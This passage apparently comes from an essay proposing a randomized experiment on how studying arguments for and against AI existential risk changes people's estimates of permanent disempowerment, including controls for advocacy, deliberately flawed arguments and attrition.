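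The same experiment could show how studying changes people's estimates. Researchers would compare everyone who was offered money with everyone who wasn't, whether or not they took the course. Comparing those who took the course with those who didn't wouldn't be enough, because the keenest people would again select themselves. If the average estimate is 5% among those offered money and 4% among the rest, the offer raised it by one percentage point. The offer got an extra 50% of the group to study, so studying must have raised those people's estimates by an average of two points (1 ÷ 0.5). This calculation assumes that the offer itself doesn't raise anyone's estimate, for example by suggesting that a subject people are paid to study must be serious. Paying a third group to take an equally long course on asteroid impacts would help check that assumption.

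The course should include Carlsmith's premises, Thorstad's objections and the best replies to both. Some participants could read only the case for danger, and others only the case against it. If each of these groups moved towards the case it had read, the experiment would have measured the effect of advocacy, and the newcomers' reaction at Harvard would be weaker evidence.

Researchers could also vary the quality of the argument by preparing a second version of the case for danger in which one step plainly doesn't follow. Experts from both sides would confirm the flaw. If participants found the flawed version just as persuasive, their acceptance of the sound one would be very weak evidence. The same test would work for the case against danger. Researchers would have to tell participants about the flaw afterwards.

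Judges from both sides could question participants to check whether they had engaged with the argument, without knowing what they believed. Participants would privately estimate the likelihood of a clearly defined outcome that includes permanent disempowerment, and do so again six months later. Some would probably drop out, and those who were bored or unconvinced might do so first, so the researchers would need to follow up with everyone who received an offer, not just those who finished.

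Finally, the researchers could repeat the experiment with employees of AI companies, staff of AI safety organisations and people with no stake in the answer, matching them by their initial estimates. If company employees noticed the flaw in the case for danger more often than the flaw in the case against it, and safety staff did the reverse, differences in prior beliefs could hardly explain the result. If all three groups noticed both flaws equally often, their incentives would probably matter more for whether they start reading than for what they conclude.
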